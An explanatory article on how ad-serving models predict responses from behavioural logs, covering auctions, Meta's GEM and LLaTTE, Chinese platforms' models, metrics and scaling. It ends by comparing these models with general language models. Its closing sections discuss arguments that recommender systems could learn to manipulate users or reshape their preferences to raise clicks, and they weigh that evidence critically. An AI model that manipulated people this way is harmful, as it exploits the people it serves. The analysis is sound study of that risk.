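# Personalised advertising built on behavioural data: how ad-serving models compare with general language models, and what they risk

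## How an online advert is chosen

Personalised advertising means choosing adverts separately for each person, using what the seller of the advertising space knows about them. Online, most of that knowledge comes from records that websites and apps keep of what people viewed, clicked and bought, along with the time, the device and often the place. These records are behavioural metadata, which covers what a person did and when, but not the content of anything they said or wrote. An ad-serving model is a machine-learning model trained on such records to predict how a given person will respond to a given advert. Its predictions help decide which advert appears.

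Personalised advertising pays for much of what people use online for free. Search engines, social networks and video services earn most of their money by selling their users' attention to advertisers (Zardiashvili, 2024, *Power and dignity*). Marketplaces and app stores earn mainly from commission, though Amazon now sells a lot of advertising too.

The research firm WARC Media expects advertisers worldwide to spend $1.34 trillion in 2026, 11.9% more than the year before, according to Podnews' *Global advertising spend surges 11.9% to $1.34trn this year despite consumer caution* (2026). That total includes television and billboards, which mostly show everyone the same adverts, but social media accounts for $394.6 billion of it, search for $295.7 billion, and retail media (adverts that shops sell on their own sites) for $202.1 billion. Outside China, Alphabet (which owns Google and YouTube),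 Amazon, and Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram) together collect 59.7% of all advertising money. WPP Media, part of the advertising group WPP, puts the same three companies' share at 57.6% and advertising's share of world GDP at its highest since 1999.

Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of Meta's $64.60 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and 3.64 billion people used its apps on an average day in September, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). That is roughly $17 of advertising revenue per daily user over three months. Meta has published a good deal about how its system picks adverts, some of it to comply with EU law, so its apps are a convenient example.

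### What the advertiser decides

A small company that wants to sell running socks on Instagram has three decisions to make. *Close Enough?* (2022), a study of how to measure the effects of Facebook advertising, sets them out in order: the company picks an objective, picks an audience, and supplies the "creative", meaning the picture, video and text that people will see.

The objective matters most for the later steps because it determines which action the models predict. If the company wants visitors, the relevant measure is the click-through rate, the share of an advert's showings that people click. If it wants sales, the relevant event is a conversion, which means any action an advertiser pays to obtain, such as a purchase, a sign-up or an app installation.

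The company can choose its audience by age range, place or interest. It can also upload a list of customers' email addresses, or target people who have visited its website or a "lookalike" audience of people who resemble its existing customers. Instagram's help pages list all of these options. Alternatively, the company can leave the choice of audience largely to Meta's automated tools.

The bid comes last. Meta's *Bidding overview* for software developers defines it as the amount the advertiser wants to spend to get one result of the chosen kind. Instead of naming a price for each result, an advertiser on Facebook can set a ceiling and let the platform bid on its behalf, as *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) describes.

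When advertisers pay only for measurable responses such as clicks, the platform must predict how likely each advert is to be clicked before it can tell which one is worth showing. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) gives this as the reason click prediction was central to most online advertising systems. Facebook then had about 750 million daily users and a million active advertisers.

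### What the platform knows about the person

The person who will see the advert has used Instagram for years and is about to open it again. Each thing she has done there has left an entry in a log. *LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on one of Meta's largest advertising models, describes entries that contain a timestamp, the type of action, an identifier for the item acted on, the part of the app where it happened, and other metadata. Some entries also include a numerical summary of what the item was about, so the model has some information about the content she looked at without needing her own words. In the paper's experiments, a single person's history contained between 500 and 5,000 actions.

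Besides this history, the same model uses demographic details, her past dealings with the advertiser, the time of day, her device, and facts about the advert, including the page it links to.

Much of the useful behaviour happens outside the platform. Instagram says its models may use a person's activity "on and off Meta technologies". A shop can share this outside activity by putting a small piece of the platform's code on its web pages, which sends a report when someone looks at a product or buys it. A cookie, a small file that a website stores in the browser, lets a company recognise the same browser on a later visit, and an advertising identifier lets it recognise the same phone across apps. Shops can also send their sales records directly to the platform, which matches them to accounts by email address or telephone number.

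The platform uses these reports to learn what a person has been shopping for and whether a sale followed an earlier advert. Without reports of sales, a platform could learn to predict clicks but would have very little data for learning to predict purchases, since most purchases take place on other companies' sites.

Instagram gives mild examples of what this data may suggest about a user, such as an interest in cooking or fitness. The same data also allows more sensitive inferences. The hours at which a phone is active show roughly when its owner sleeps and when that pattern changes. Location data reveals where the owner lives and works. A run of purchases can point to a pregnancy, and repeated visits to pages about one disease can point to a diagnosis, either the visitor's own or that of someone close to them.

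An ad-serving model doesn't have to draw any of these conclusions in words. It takes in the history and puts out a probability, and if people with a certain pattern of late-night browsing tend to respond to a certain kind of advert, the model can use the pattern without anyone having labelled it. Deleting the category "expectant parents" from the advertiser's menu therefore leaves the underlying regularity where it was. (Several laws restrict the collection and use of such data, more tightly in Europe than in the United States.)

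### From tens of millions of adverts to a few

Most of the sorting is over before the user touches the screen. Meta (2024), in an overview of its profiling methods that the EU's Digital Markets Act requires it to publish, explains that its systems continuously check, rank and index tens of millions of adverts. At this stage they use facts that are not specific to the user, such as image quality and how the advertiser's other adverts have performed.

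When someone opens or refreshes the app, it sends an ad request, which signals that there is space to show that person new adverts. The next step is retrieval, which selects the adverts that look relevant to the person. In an engineering post about its retrieval system, Andromeda, Meta (2024) describes cutting tens of millions of candidates to a few thousand. The pool keeps growing, partly because software now makes many of the adverts. In one month, more than a million advertisers used Meta's generative tools to produce over 15 million adverts.

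A platform retrieves a list of candidate adverts before making careful predictions because it doesn't have time to assess every advert in depth. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) explains that there is too much traffic and there are too many campaigns to run a deep neural network on every possible advert for every request. A process that needs less computation therefore makes the long list, and larger models work on what remains. Xiong and colleagues describe the most demanding stage as ranking hundreds of candidates within milliseconds. For each candidate, the models estimate the chance that this person will click or buy at this moment on this device, which Meta calls the estimated action rate.

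### The auction

The surviving adverts then compete for the space. Meta's rule, as *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) states it, is short:

**total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score**

The advert with the highest total value wins. One advertiser may offer money per click and another per sale, so the multiplication converts both bids into dollars per showing to let the platform compare them. *Randomized algorithms for precise measurement of differentially-private, personalized recommendations* (2023) describes the same conversion for search advertising, where the platform first filters adverts by the words a person types.

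The following example of the rule uses invented figures. The sock company's advert (B) competes with an advert for a mattress (A), and we first assume that their quality scores are equal.

| | Bid per purchase | Estimated chance of purchase | Value of one showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advert A (mattress) | $40 | 0.5% | $0.20 |
| Advert B (socks) | $10 | 3% | $0.30 |

Advert B wins, although its bid is a quarter of A's. Its advertiser also pays less than it bid, because Facebook runs a modified second-price auction, in which the winner pays only the minimum needed to win, as *Close Enough?* notes. B needed to match $0.20 a showing, which at a 3% chance of purchase comes to about $6.67 per sale, against a bid of $10.

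A better prediction can change which advert is shown, even if nothing else changes. Suppose the 3% was an average over everyone in the sock company's audience, and a better model takes into account that this person bought six pairs last week. The estimate for her drops to 1%, the showing is worth $0.10 to the sock company, and she sees the mattress advert instead. Another person has spent the evening comparing mattresses, so the model raises the mattress advert's estimate for him from 0.5% to 2%. The showing is now worth $0.80 to the mattress company, and he sees the mattress advert too. Neither advertiser has changed its bid, budget or picture. A platform can therefore improve its results for advertisers by predicting better, without making any advert more persuasive.

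The estimate also has to be numerically accurate, because it is used to set the price. Suppose the model puts B at 3% when the true figure is 1%. If the sock company pays for each showing, it spends $0.20 a time and needs a hundred showings to make one sale, so each sale costs it $20, twice what it was willing to pay. If it pays only when someone buys, the platform bears the loss. It collects less than $0.07 a showing, whereas with a correct estimate A would have won the space and paid $0.10. Across billions of showings, a small improvement in accuracy is worth a large engineering effort.

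Even the winning prediction, 3%, means that the person will almost certainly not buy the socks. Ad-serving models are useful because they are slightly more accurate than the alternative over a very large number of predictions, even though they can't reliably predict what any one person will do.

The quality score is the part of the rule that most directly reflects the viewer's interests. Instagram says the score takes into account whether people view or hide the advert, and counts sensationalised language and "engagement bait" (posts that solicit reactions) against it. In the example, B would have lost the auction if its quality score had been more than ten cents below the mattress advert's. Instagram says it wants the winner to maximise value "for both people and businesses", but the factors it names concern the advert, not whether the buyer was glad of the purchase a month later.

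In real auctions, the advert with the highest value is sometimes not shown, because platforms avoid showing one person the same advertiser repeatedly and spread each budget across the day. Meta's machine learning also controls all three quantities in the formula, including the bid, and advertisers cannot see them.

The winning sock advert goes into a queue. According to Meta's overview for the EU, the system makes final checks on placement and price, and the advert appears only if she scrolls far enough to reach it. If she has just hidden another advert from the same company, the system removes the sock advert from the queue. If the advert does appear, the system logs whether she taps it, hides it or scrolls past, and that entry becomes training data for the next version of the model.

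### Predicting a purchase and causing one

The estimated action rate is a forecast of what a person will do after seeing an advert, but it does not measure whether the advert made the difference. Someone who had already decided to buy those socks tonight has a very high action rate, so the rule above will spend the sock company's money on reaching her.

Telling the two apart takes an experiment. An A/B test randomly assigns people to two versions of something, such as two ranking models, and compares the outcomes. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the versions. To measure an advert's effect, the experimenter withholds it from a random group. The difference in outcomes between that group and people who were eligible to see the advert is called lift.

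Even a randomised comparison of adverts can mislead when an ad-serving model chooses who sees each one. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) deals with one such case. An advertiser tests two adverts on two random groups, but within each group the delivery system still chooses the people most likely to respond to that advert. The two adverts therefore reach different sorts of people, and the result reflects both the advert's appeal and the make-up of its audience.

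Whether an advert leaves the person who sees it worse off is a third, separate question. An advert can cause a purchase that the buyer is pleased with for years, or it can sell nothing and still upset someone.

The AI systems that most people have used directly, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on general language models, which are built for a different purpose from ad-serving models. Developers train a general language model on a vast quantity of text to predict the next word, then tune it to follow instructions. This tuning usually includes reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a higher score. The score might come from a person who prefers one answer to another, or from a check that a piece of code runs. A developer could also use clicks or sales as the score.

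Ad-serving models are built on logs of what billions of people did when they were shown a particular item, whereas text records what people chose to write down. The companies that hold these logs earn more when their models predict responses better. The worry is that a system built on this data and this incentive might learn to get responses that people would not endorse, even if nobody intended it to. Do models tuned so closely to human responses pose risks that general language models do not?

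## How behaviour records become predictions

The auction for the sock advert depended on one estimate, the 3% chance that a particular person would buy. Several of the largest platforms now produce such estimates with transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. Here the input is a sequence of actions instead of words.

Meta has described two connected systems of this kind. GEM (Generative Ads Recommendation Model) is a foundation model, here meaning a large model trained on broad data so that Meta can transfer its knowledge to many smaller ones. Despite the name, Meta uses it to improve predictions about adverts, not to write them. LLaTTE is a design for the part of the system that handles each person's history. In an engineering post from August 2026, Meta calls the platform built on this design a core component of GEM.

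### Turning actions into tokens

Suppose the log records that someone tapped an advert for running shoes in her Instagram feed at 21:40 on Tuesday. The model has separate tables for action types, items and places in the app, and each row holds a list of numbers called an embedding. It looks up the rows for "tap", for that shoe advert and for the feed, adds numbers that encode the time and other metadata, and runs all of this through a small neural network. The result is a single list of numbers, 256 of them in several of the versions that Xiong and colleagues tested. They call this list a token, by analogy with the pieces of text that language models process. Her history becomes a sequence of these tokens, ordered from oldest to newest.

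The numbers in the tables start out arbitrary, and training, rather than an engineer, adjusts them to make the predictions more accurate. If the same people tend to click on running shoes and on foam rollers, the rows for those two adverts can move towards similar values, even if nobody at Meta has noticed the connection.

These tables hold nearly all of GEM's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In a second post from August 2026, about how it trains the model, Meta says the tables have trillions of parameters and the rest of the network has billions. Each prediction uses only the rows it needs, so the total isn't directly comparable with the size of a language model.

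A new advert has no record of responses, so its row holds nothing useful yet. Meta therefore adds a second kind of embedding, which summarises the advert's content. Xiong and colleagues obtain these summaries from fine-tuned versions of Llama, Meta's language model, and from other models that process text and images together. This means Meta's ad-serving models use a language model's output as one of their inputs.

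### Weighing the past against one advert

The next step works out which past actions matter for the advert under consideration. In the fast model that scores adverts, LLaTTE adds a few extra tokens to the end of the sequence, which encode the candidate advert, the person and the circumstances of the request. An operation called attention then compares these query tokens with every action in the history and gives each action a weight:

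**weight of action t = exp(q·kₜ / √d) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all actions**

Here q is a list of numbers computed from the query token, kₜ is a list computed from action t, and d is the length of each list. The product q·kₜ is large when the two lists match well. Taking exponentials makes every weight positive, and dividing by the total makes the weights add up to one.

Suppose a history contains only three actions. A past purchase of running shoes scores 2 against the sock advert, a video about marathons scores 1 and a recipe scores 0. These scores give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model multiplies another list of numbers from each action by that action's weight and adds up the results to get a summary of the history as it bears on socks. If the query were a mattress advert, the same three actions would get different weights and produce a different summary.

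LLaTTE repeats this in several layers, each working on the output of the one before, so that later layers can respond to combinations of actions. To save time, the fast version drops older actions as it moves through the layers. A separate network then combines the summary with facts that aren't part of a sequence, such as the person's age or the advertiser's record, and calculates a separate probability for each outcome, such as a click or a conversion.

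The number of past actions the model uses depends on where it runs. Xiong and colleagues say their experiments used 500 to 5,000 actions, but their main test of history length used 200 to 1,600, and the model that scores live adverts handles about 400 of each type. In the main test, error fell with each increase in history length. The model gave the most weight to recent actions and a fair amount to older ones. The weights also rose sharply at 24-hour intervals, which Xiong and colleagues take as a sign that people return to the same interests at similar times of day. They present this as a preliminary finding, and a large weight doesn't prove that removing the action would have changed the prediction much.

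The kind of action matters as well as the number. With the history fixed at 1,000 actions, an even mix of advert views and conversions gave the lowest error. Using only views raised the error by 0.15%, and using only conversions raised it by 0.105%. A conversion is stronger evidence of what someone wants than a view, but conversions are so rare that a thousand of them go back much further in time than a thousand views.

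An experiment at Tencent, the Chinese company that owns WeChat, shows how much records of people's behaviour improve predictions based on their fixed attributes. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LFM4Ads*, measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen showing of an advert that led to a click above one that didn't. A model guessing at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. They started with a foundation model that used only fixed attributes, then added people's histories and passed the results to a model that predicts clicks on adverts. Records of how people had dealt with adverts raised the click model's AUC by 0.042, records of the ordinary content they had looked at raised it by 0.031, and both together raised it by 0.052. These are very large gains in a field where researchers treat 0.001 as worth having.

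### A slow model and a fast one

Attention over thousands of actions takes too long to run while someone waits for an app to load. Meta's ranking system handles trillions of requests a day, so Meta splits the work between two models of the same design.

The slow model runs on its own cluster of chips, away from the auction. It compresses a long stretch of one person's history, without reference to any advert, into 2,048 numbers, which Meta stores. It runs again for that person only after she does something Meta counts as valuable, usually a conversion. When she next opens the app, the fast model fetches the stored numbers, combines them with her recent actions, and scores each candidate advert.

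If she buys a mattress on Monday and the shop reports the sale, that report can trigger a new summary. If she then looks at running shoes on Tuesday evening without buying any, the stored summary doesn't include this browsing, but the fast model receives it directly and can react within the same session.

The slow model uses more than 45 times as much computation on the history as the fast one. But Xiong and colleagues found no measurable change in the response time that 99% of requests stay within, because the fast model only looks up a finished result.

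The split reduces accuracy somewhat. The slow model doesn't know which adverts will come up later, so it has to keep what is useful for adverts in general and may lose a detail that matters only for wool socks. In one comparison, an upgrade that cut the slow model's error by 0.14% cut the fast model's error by 0.07%. Half of the improvement was lost, which is less than the 70% to 75% that Xiong and colleagues give as the usual loss in such systems.

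ByteDance, the Chinese company behind the video app Douyin, has tried to avoid that loss. *SepLRM* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also encodes the history once, but stores a short list of numbers for every action instead of a single summary for the person. Each smaller model can then run its own attention over the stored actions, based on the adverts it handles. The researchers built a LLaTTE-style system for comparison and tested both on shopping data from Douyin. A model without the long history had an AUC of 0.8413, the LLaTTE-style system reached 0.8491, and SepLRM reached 0.8501, the same as a model that processed the whole history from scratch. The single summary therefore kept about 89% of the gain from using the long history. The exact gap deserves some caution because the researchers were testing their own system against a competing design, but the result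 fits Meta's own account of where information is lost.

Storing every action takes far more space than storing one summary. A version that keeps one shared record per person, instead of one per training example, needed 1.3% of the storage and kept 92% of the benefit.

### From one large model to hundreds of small ones

Meta uses hundreds of models for its adverts, specialised by app, by part of the app and by the action the advertiser wants. Many have little data to learn from. Billions of people see adverts every day, but few click and fewer buy, so there may be little data on a particular kind of purchase in one part of Facebook.

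Meta explained in a November 2025 post that its GEM model learns from how people respond to adverts and interact with ordinary posts across Facebook, Instagram and business messaging. What it learns from video adverts on Instagram can improve predictions for the Facebook feed.

It passes on this knowledge partly by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce both the recorded outcomes and the predictions of a large "teacher" model. If two people see the mattress advert and scroll past, the log records a zero for both, even if one was far more likely to buy. If the teacher estimates that one had a 2% chance of buying and the other a 0.01% chance, the student gets much more information from those estimates than from two zeros.

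When distillation is used in advertising, the teacher's predictions may be out of date by the time the student trains on them. Meta adds a small component that corrects these predictions using the latest real outcomes. Meta also gives the small models some of GEM's embeddings and reuses parts of GEM's network in them. Some knowledge passes from GEM to a mid-sized model for one area, and then to the small models that choose adverts for users. Meta says these methods together transfer knowledge twice as effectively as standard distillation.

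Starting from a foundation model's parameters should help a small model most where data is scarce, and Jiang and colleagues found that it did. They used public data from a video app, divided into parts of very unequal size, and compared small models that started this way with ones trained from scratch. The average gain in AUC was 0.0016. The gain was about 0.023 in a part of the app with only 17,430 of the 11.7 million records, and almost zero in the largest part, which had two-thirds of the records.

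Meta is also merging its small models into larger ones that cover several apps and goals. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the company had eliminated about 100 small models this way by late 2025.

Training GEM takes several thousand of the newest graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computation. Over the 12 months to August 2026, Meta quadrupled the computation that goes into training it, partly by using the chips more efficiently. Personal histories range from hundreds to tens of thousands of tokens, and padding them all to the same length, as developers often do with text, could waste up to half of the computation. Meta wrote software that handles uneven lengths directly. Together with many other changes, this doubled the share of the chips' theoretical capacity that training uses, to between 20% and 25%. The rest of the increase must have come from more chips, faster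 chips or longer runs.

### Constant retraining

An ad-serving model goes out of date quickly because campaigns end, new products appear, and a person shopping for a pram in March may have no use for one in June. Meta updates GEM continuously with new data, and contrasts this with how developers train language models.

Tencent's system shows how such an update works. When a person and an advert come together, the foundation model computes a list of numbers that describes the match and blends it into the stored description of that person:

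**new description = β × old description + (1 − β) × latest match**

The weight β lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the time between updates grows. For someone who uses the app all day, β is close to 1, so each new advert changes the description only slightly. For someone who returns after a month, β is close to 0, so the description depends almost entirely on the latest evidence. When Jiang and colleagues set β to zero for everyone, so that the description reflected only the last advert, accuracy and sales both fell. Once the person reacts to the advert, the system also adjusts the parameters of both the foundation model and the smaller one.

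Continuous training creates a loop, because the model's choice of adverts determines which outcomes it can learn from. It gets no record of how someone would have responded to the adverts that lost the auction. A platform could find out by showing people random adverts, but that costs money. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, partly avoids the problem by using a second model to estimate how much revenue an unshown advert would have earned. The company trains its ad model, GR4AD, on those estimates as well as on real responses (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising*). The second model was itself trained only on adverts people had seen, so its estimates may be least reliable for the adverts that differ most from what the platform usually shows.

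### Measuring the error

Someone who tries to predict clicks can look very accurate without knowing anything. If 1% of showings lead to a click, a model that always predicts "no click" is right 99% of the time. Meta therefore uses normalised entropy, which compares a model's error with the error from always guessing the average rate:

**NE = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln ŷᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − ŷᵢ)] ÷ −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]**

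N is the number of showings and p is the share that led to a click. For each showing i, yᵢ is 1 if the person clicked and 0 if not, and ŷᵢ is the model's predicted probability of a click. The numerator is the model's average log loss, a penalty that grows as the predicted probability of the actual outcome falls. When a person clicks, the penalty is 4.6 if the model predicted a 1% chance of a click and 0.7 if it predicted 50%.

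At a 1% click rate, predicting the average every time gives a log loss of 0.01 × 4.605 + 0.99 × 0.01005, or about 0.056. If a model achieves 0.0448, its normalised entropy is 0.0448 ÷ 0.056 = 0.80, which means its log loss is a fifth lower. A score of 1 means the model is no better than predicting the average, and 0 would mean its predictions are perfect. Unlike AUC, which depends only on the order of the predictions, normalised entropy also gets worse if the probabilities are systematically too high or too low. It therefore suits a system that uses the probabilities to set prices.

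Xiong and colleagues treat a 0.02% reduction as statistically significant on Meta's data and large enough to affect revenue measurably. In the example, that would lower the score only from 0.80 to 0.79984.

A rough calculation shows how a 0.02% fall in log loss can reflect a much larger change in individual predictions. Suppose a better model correctly moves predictions up or down by a typical proportion r. At a 1% click rate, the average log loss then falls by about 0.01 × r² ÷ 2. For this to equal 0.02% of 0.0448, r has to be about 4%, which means correcting a typical prediction from 1% to 1.04% or 0.96%. Because the fall depends on r squared, even a sizeable correction barely changes the log loss. Most of the remaining error comes from chance events that no model could predict.

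By the same reckoning, a reduction of 0.25% corresponds to typical corrections of about 15%. Corrections of that size will often change which advert wins the auction. Xiong and colleagues reported this reduction when Meta put both LLaTTE models into its main ad-ranking system. Across several large A/B tests, it came with 4.3% more conversions on Facebook's feed and short videos, worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If revenue rises in proportion to the reduction, meeting the 0.02% threshold is worth roughly $8 million to $70 million a year.

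### What more computation buys

Developers of language models found that error falls along a smooth curve as they add data, parameters and computation. These scaling laws let a company estimate how well a larger model will perform before paying to train it. Xiong and colleagues tested whether the same holds for models trained on behavioural data. They trained versions of the slow model that differed in depth (the number of layers), width (the length of each token's list of numbers) and the length of the history. Unless they noted otherwise, they trained each version on 30 billion examples from Meta's live traffic, using 128 chips.

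Error fell linearly with the logarithm of computation, so each tenfold increase in computation brought about the same improvement. The size of that improvement depended on how the extra computation was used. In the fast model, a tenfold increase used for longer histories cut normalised entropy by about 0.24%, compared with about 0.1% for extra depth or width. At that rate, 21% more computation for longer histories is enough for a meaningful 0.02% reduction. But the fast model can't take any longer to run, and the slow one improves by only about 0.09% for each tenfold increase in the computation used for longer histories. Only half of that improvement carries over to the fast model. To get the same 0.02% reduction there, Meta would need to use about 2.7 times as much computation in the slow model.

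Parts of these networks are surprisingly small. Xiong and colleagues compared four shapes for the component that processes the history, and the best had eight layers and 2.3 million parameters. One with two very wide layers and three times as many parameters did half as well.

They also argue that scaling requires summaries of each item's content, but their figures support only the weaker claim that summaries increase the gain from scaling. Going from one layer to four reduced error by 0.118% with the summaries and by 0.07% with item identifiers alone. The smaller reduction is still more than three times their own threshold for a meaningful gain.

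Kuaishou tested how model size affects advertising revenue. Unlike Meta's models, its GR4AD model gives each advert a code of three symbols and generates the codes one symbol at a time, much as a language model generates text. Xue and colleagues ran live A/B tests with four sizes of the model, from 0.03 billion to 0.32 billion parameters, and kept everything else fixed. Revenue rose with each increase in size, from 2.13% above Kuaishou's previous system with the smallest model to 4.43% above it with the largest. With model size fixed, widening the search from 128 to 1,024 candidate codes at once raised the gain from 2.33% to 4.21%.

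Besides model size, the training method also raised revenue. GR4AD's training gives more weight to purchases than to clicks, and more to users who have been worth more to advertisers. A further stage uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for picking adverts with higher expected revenue, so the model no longer only predicts what people will respond to. In Kuaishou's tests, adding this stage lifted the revenue gain from 2.80% to 3.86%.

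There is less agreement about how long the improvement can continue. Meta said in August 2026 that its curve showed no sign of levelling off. Chen and colleagues, however, found diminishing returns on Douyin's shopping data. Their fitted curve levels off at an AUC of about 0.8512, and their largest models were already within 0.001 of that. Both findings can be true, since a ceiling for one dataset and one design needn't apply to another, but the Douyin result is a reason not to extend Meta's straight line very far.

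The best way to train a behavioural model also changes with scale. In *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences*, Brüel Gabrielsson (2026) carried out about 600 training runs on retail records of searches, views and purchases. The models predicted a shopper's next action, not the response to an advert. The best ratio of training actions to model parameters fell from about 340 with little computation to about 36 with 10,000 times as much, which is close to the ratio language-model developers use. Brüel Gabrielsson also found that a model's training error did not always reliably indicate how well it ranked products from the full catalogue.

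Other companies have run into the same problem in live systems. One version of Tencent's foundation model predicted clicks more accurately but reduced sales. At ByteDance, the most accurate shared model was not the one that helped the smaller models most. Because a lower error rate doesn't guarantee better results, platforms test each new model on live users before adopting it.

### The gains that companies report

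The live tests measure different things, so the results below are not a ranking. The last row comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery and shopping platform. Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) distilled a large click-prediction model there into one fast enough to use, as described in *Exploring Scaling Laws of CTR Model for Online Performance Improvement*.

| Company and source | What it introduced | Reported result |
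|---|---|---|
| Meta (Xiong and colleagues) | LLaTTE's slow and fast models | 4.3% more conversions on Facebook's feed and short videos |
| Kuaishou (Xue and colleagues) | GR4AD, in its final form | 4.28% more advertising revenue |
| ByteDance (Chen and colleagues) | A shared model of people's histories | 2.1% more "advertiser value", over nine days on 20% of traffic |
| Tencent (Jiang and colleagues) | A foundation model, in more than ten launches | 2.45% more gross merchandise value (the value of goods sold) |
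| Meituan (Lai and colleagues) | A distilled click-prediction model | 2.81% higher click-through rate |

Meta's most recent figures cover more than LLaTTE. In its August 2026 post on the design, Meta credits sequence models and its "broader modeling innovations" with a cumulative 6% more conversions on Instagram, 3% more on Facebook and 3.5% more clicks on Facebook adverts. The first launch of GEM, in spring 2025, brought 5% more conversions on Instagram and 3% more in the Facebook feed. These figures may overlap, so they can't simply be added.

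Meta's accounts show the effect of better models much less precisely. Meta (2026) reported that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 26% higher than a year earlier, while costs and expenses rose by 68%. Revenue also depends on how many people use the apps, how many adverts they see and what advertisers are willing to pay, so the growth can't be credited to better models alone.

All of these numbers come from the companies that built the systems. The live tests are still reasonably good evidence, because they compare a new model with the existing one on real traffic, and a company that misread the results would lose money. Gains of 2% to 6% over systems that engineers have been refining for years are substantial.

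But the tests measure clicks, conversions, sales and revenue, which are results for advertisers and platforms. Some of the extra conversions may be purchases that people would have made anyway. Kuaishou's revenue could have risen because advertisers sold more or because they paid more for the same sales, although Xue and colleagues report that the share of people who converted rose by about 10%. They describe the outcome as a win for the platform, advertisers and users. Their evidence that users benefited is the higher conversion rate, which they take as a sign of a better experience. They didn't ask buyers whether they were glad they had made their purchases.

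## In what sense ad models outperform general language models

People who write about AI safety have argued for years that recommender systems, rather than chatbots, are the AI systems most likely to manipulate us. Recommender systems choose which posts, videos, products or adverts a person sees, and they include ad-serving models. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon describe the effort to raise these systems' metrics as "one of the most powerful optimization processes in the world".

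In its strongest form, the argument on AI safety forums is that systems built on behavioural data are a larger manipulation threat than generative AI, for the following reasons. A platform shows people billions of items a day and records how they respond, so it can try many things on many people and keep whatever works, without needing a theory of psychology. People who feel manipulated tend to leave, and the platform can measure that too, so the methods that survive are the ones nobody notices. Targeting already earns hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while generative AI has mostly produced convincing fakes, with little sign that they change what anyone does.

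Some people who argue that ad platforms have hidden power explain badly matched adverts by saying that the platforms deliberately keep their targeting clumsy so that nobody feels watched. If good and bad targeting both count as signs of hidden power, no observation could count against the argument.

The description of ad-serving models as "more optimised" than general language models usually covers four claims, which are easier to test separately: that they train on human actions instead of words, that they get far more feedback from real people, that they learn from private histories no language model has seen, and that they better predict what a particular person will do next.

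### The training target

Ad models predict human actions and language models predict the next word, but this difference shrinks once developers tune a language model on people's preferences, because human responses then shape both kinds of model.

An ad-serving model is ordinarily trained to make accurate forecasts, with no reward for clicks themselves. If it gives the mattress advert a 0.01% chance of a click and the person scrolls past, its score is almost perfect. The pressure towards clicks comes later, when the auction favours adverts with high estimates and engineers keep the changes that raise conversions in A/B tests. "Optimised to produce purchases" is therefore a fairer description of the whole system than of the model inside it.

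Reinforcement learning moves some of that pressure into the model. Kuaishou's ad model, for example, earns a reward for picking adverts with higher expected revenue. In *Progressive Alignment of Recommender Foundation Model through Multi-Phase Post-Training*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) build a recommender for Naver Webtoon, a South Korean online comics platform. They start with a small model of reading histories and train it to predict clicks on comics that a reader hasn't tried. They also train a second model to estimate how far the reader will get through six stages, from seeing a title to finishing a paid episode. They then use reinforcement learning to make the recommender more likely to pick titles with a high estimate. They don't train it on payments alone because payments are too rare to teach it fine distinctions between titles.

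The method comes from language models, but nobody asks readers for their opinion. Choi and colleagues say their live tests show that the system optimises for long-term user satisfaction, yet the reward measures only how deeply people read and whether they pay.

So the claim about the training target is true of the systems, and it is becoming true of the models too. That doesn't mean these models learn to change people's preferences. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that the way to maximise clicks is to change people's preferences until they are easier to predict. The blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021) quotes this passage, then asks for evidence. Training directly rewards a model for changing preferences only if it gives the model credit for clicks that come much later. At Naver Webtoon, each reward depends on one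 reader and one title, so the training doesn't favour showing a comic today in order to change what the reader wants next month.

### The feedback

In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg spoke of making trillions of recommendations every day. Many of the responses arrive within seconds, from people going about their lives and spending their own money. Developers of language models also learn from how people use them, but they seldom get a clear record of whether a chatbot's answer helped.

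The number of responses overstates how much a model can learn from them, because most people don't click. When 1% of showings lead to a click, knowing whether a particular showing did provides only 0.08 bits of information on average. A billion showings then contain about 10 megabytes of information about who clicked, roughly the size of a few photographs. By the same kind of measure, one word of English text carries around ten bits, more than a hundred times as much as a showing. A model therefore learns far less from a billion showings than from a billion words, although trillions of showings still add up to a lot of information.

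The responses also don't show whether an advert caused a purchase or whether the buyer regretted it. Even so, ad-serving models have their clearest advantage here, because a platform can run an A/B test on millions of people and get results within days.

### The data

General language models learn mainly from text that people wrote, which doesn't include records of the last 5,000 things each person tapped on. In Tencent's experiment, such histories improved click prediction.

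But a language model can learn from these records if a company shares them. In *Vela* (2026), the AllSpark Team used anonymised records of what 100,000 users of a social media platform viewed, searched for, bought, posted, followed and hid over weeks to years. The team gave a language model roughly the first two-thirds of a stretch of someone's history and asked about the rest. Some questions were about what the person would buy. For others, the team told the model something the person had done and asked it to explain why, based on the earlier records.

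Training a model with 35 billion parameters on about 75,000 example answers from a much larger language model raised its score on new questions of the same kind from 51.5 to 63.0. Kimi-K3, a model 80 times its size, scored only slightly higher, at 64.0. Some of the improvement probably reflects the skill of the model that wrote the answers. A version trained on its own answers, with an eighth as many examples, gained only 2 points.

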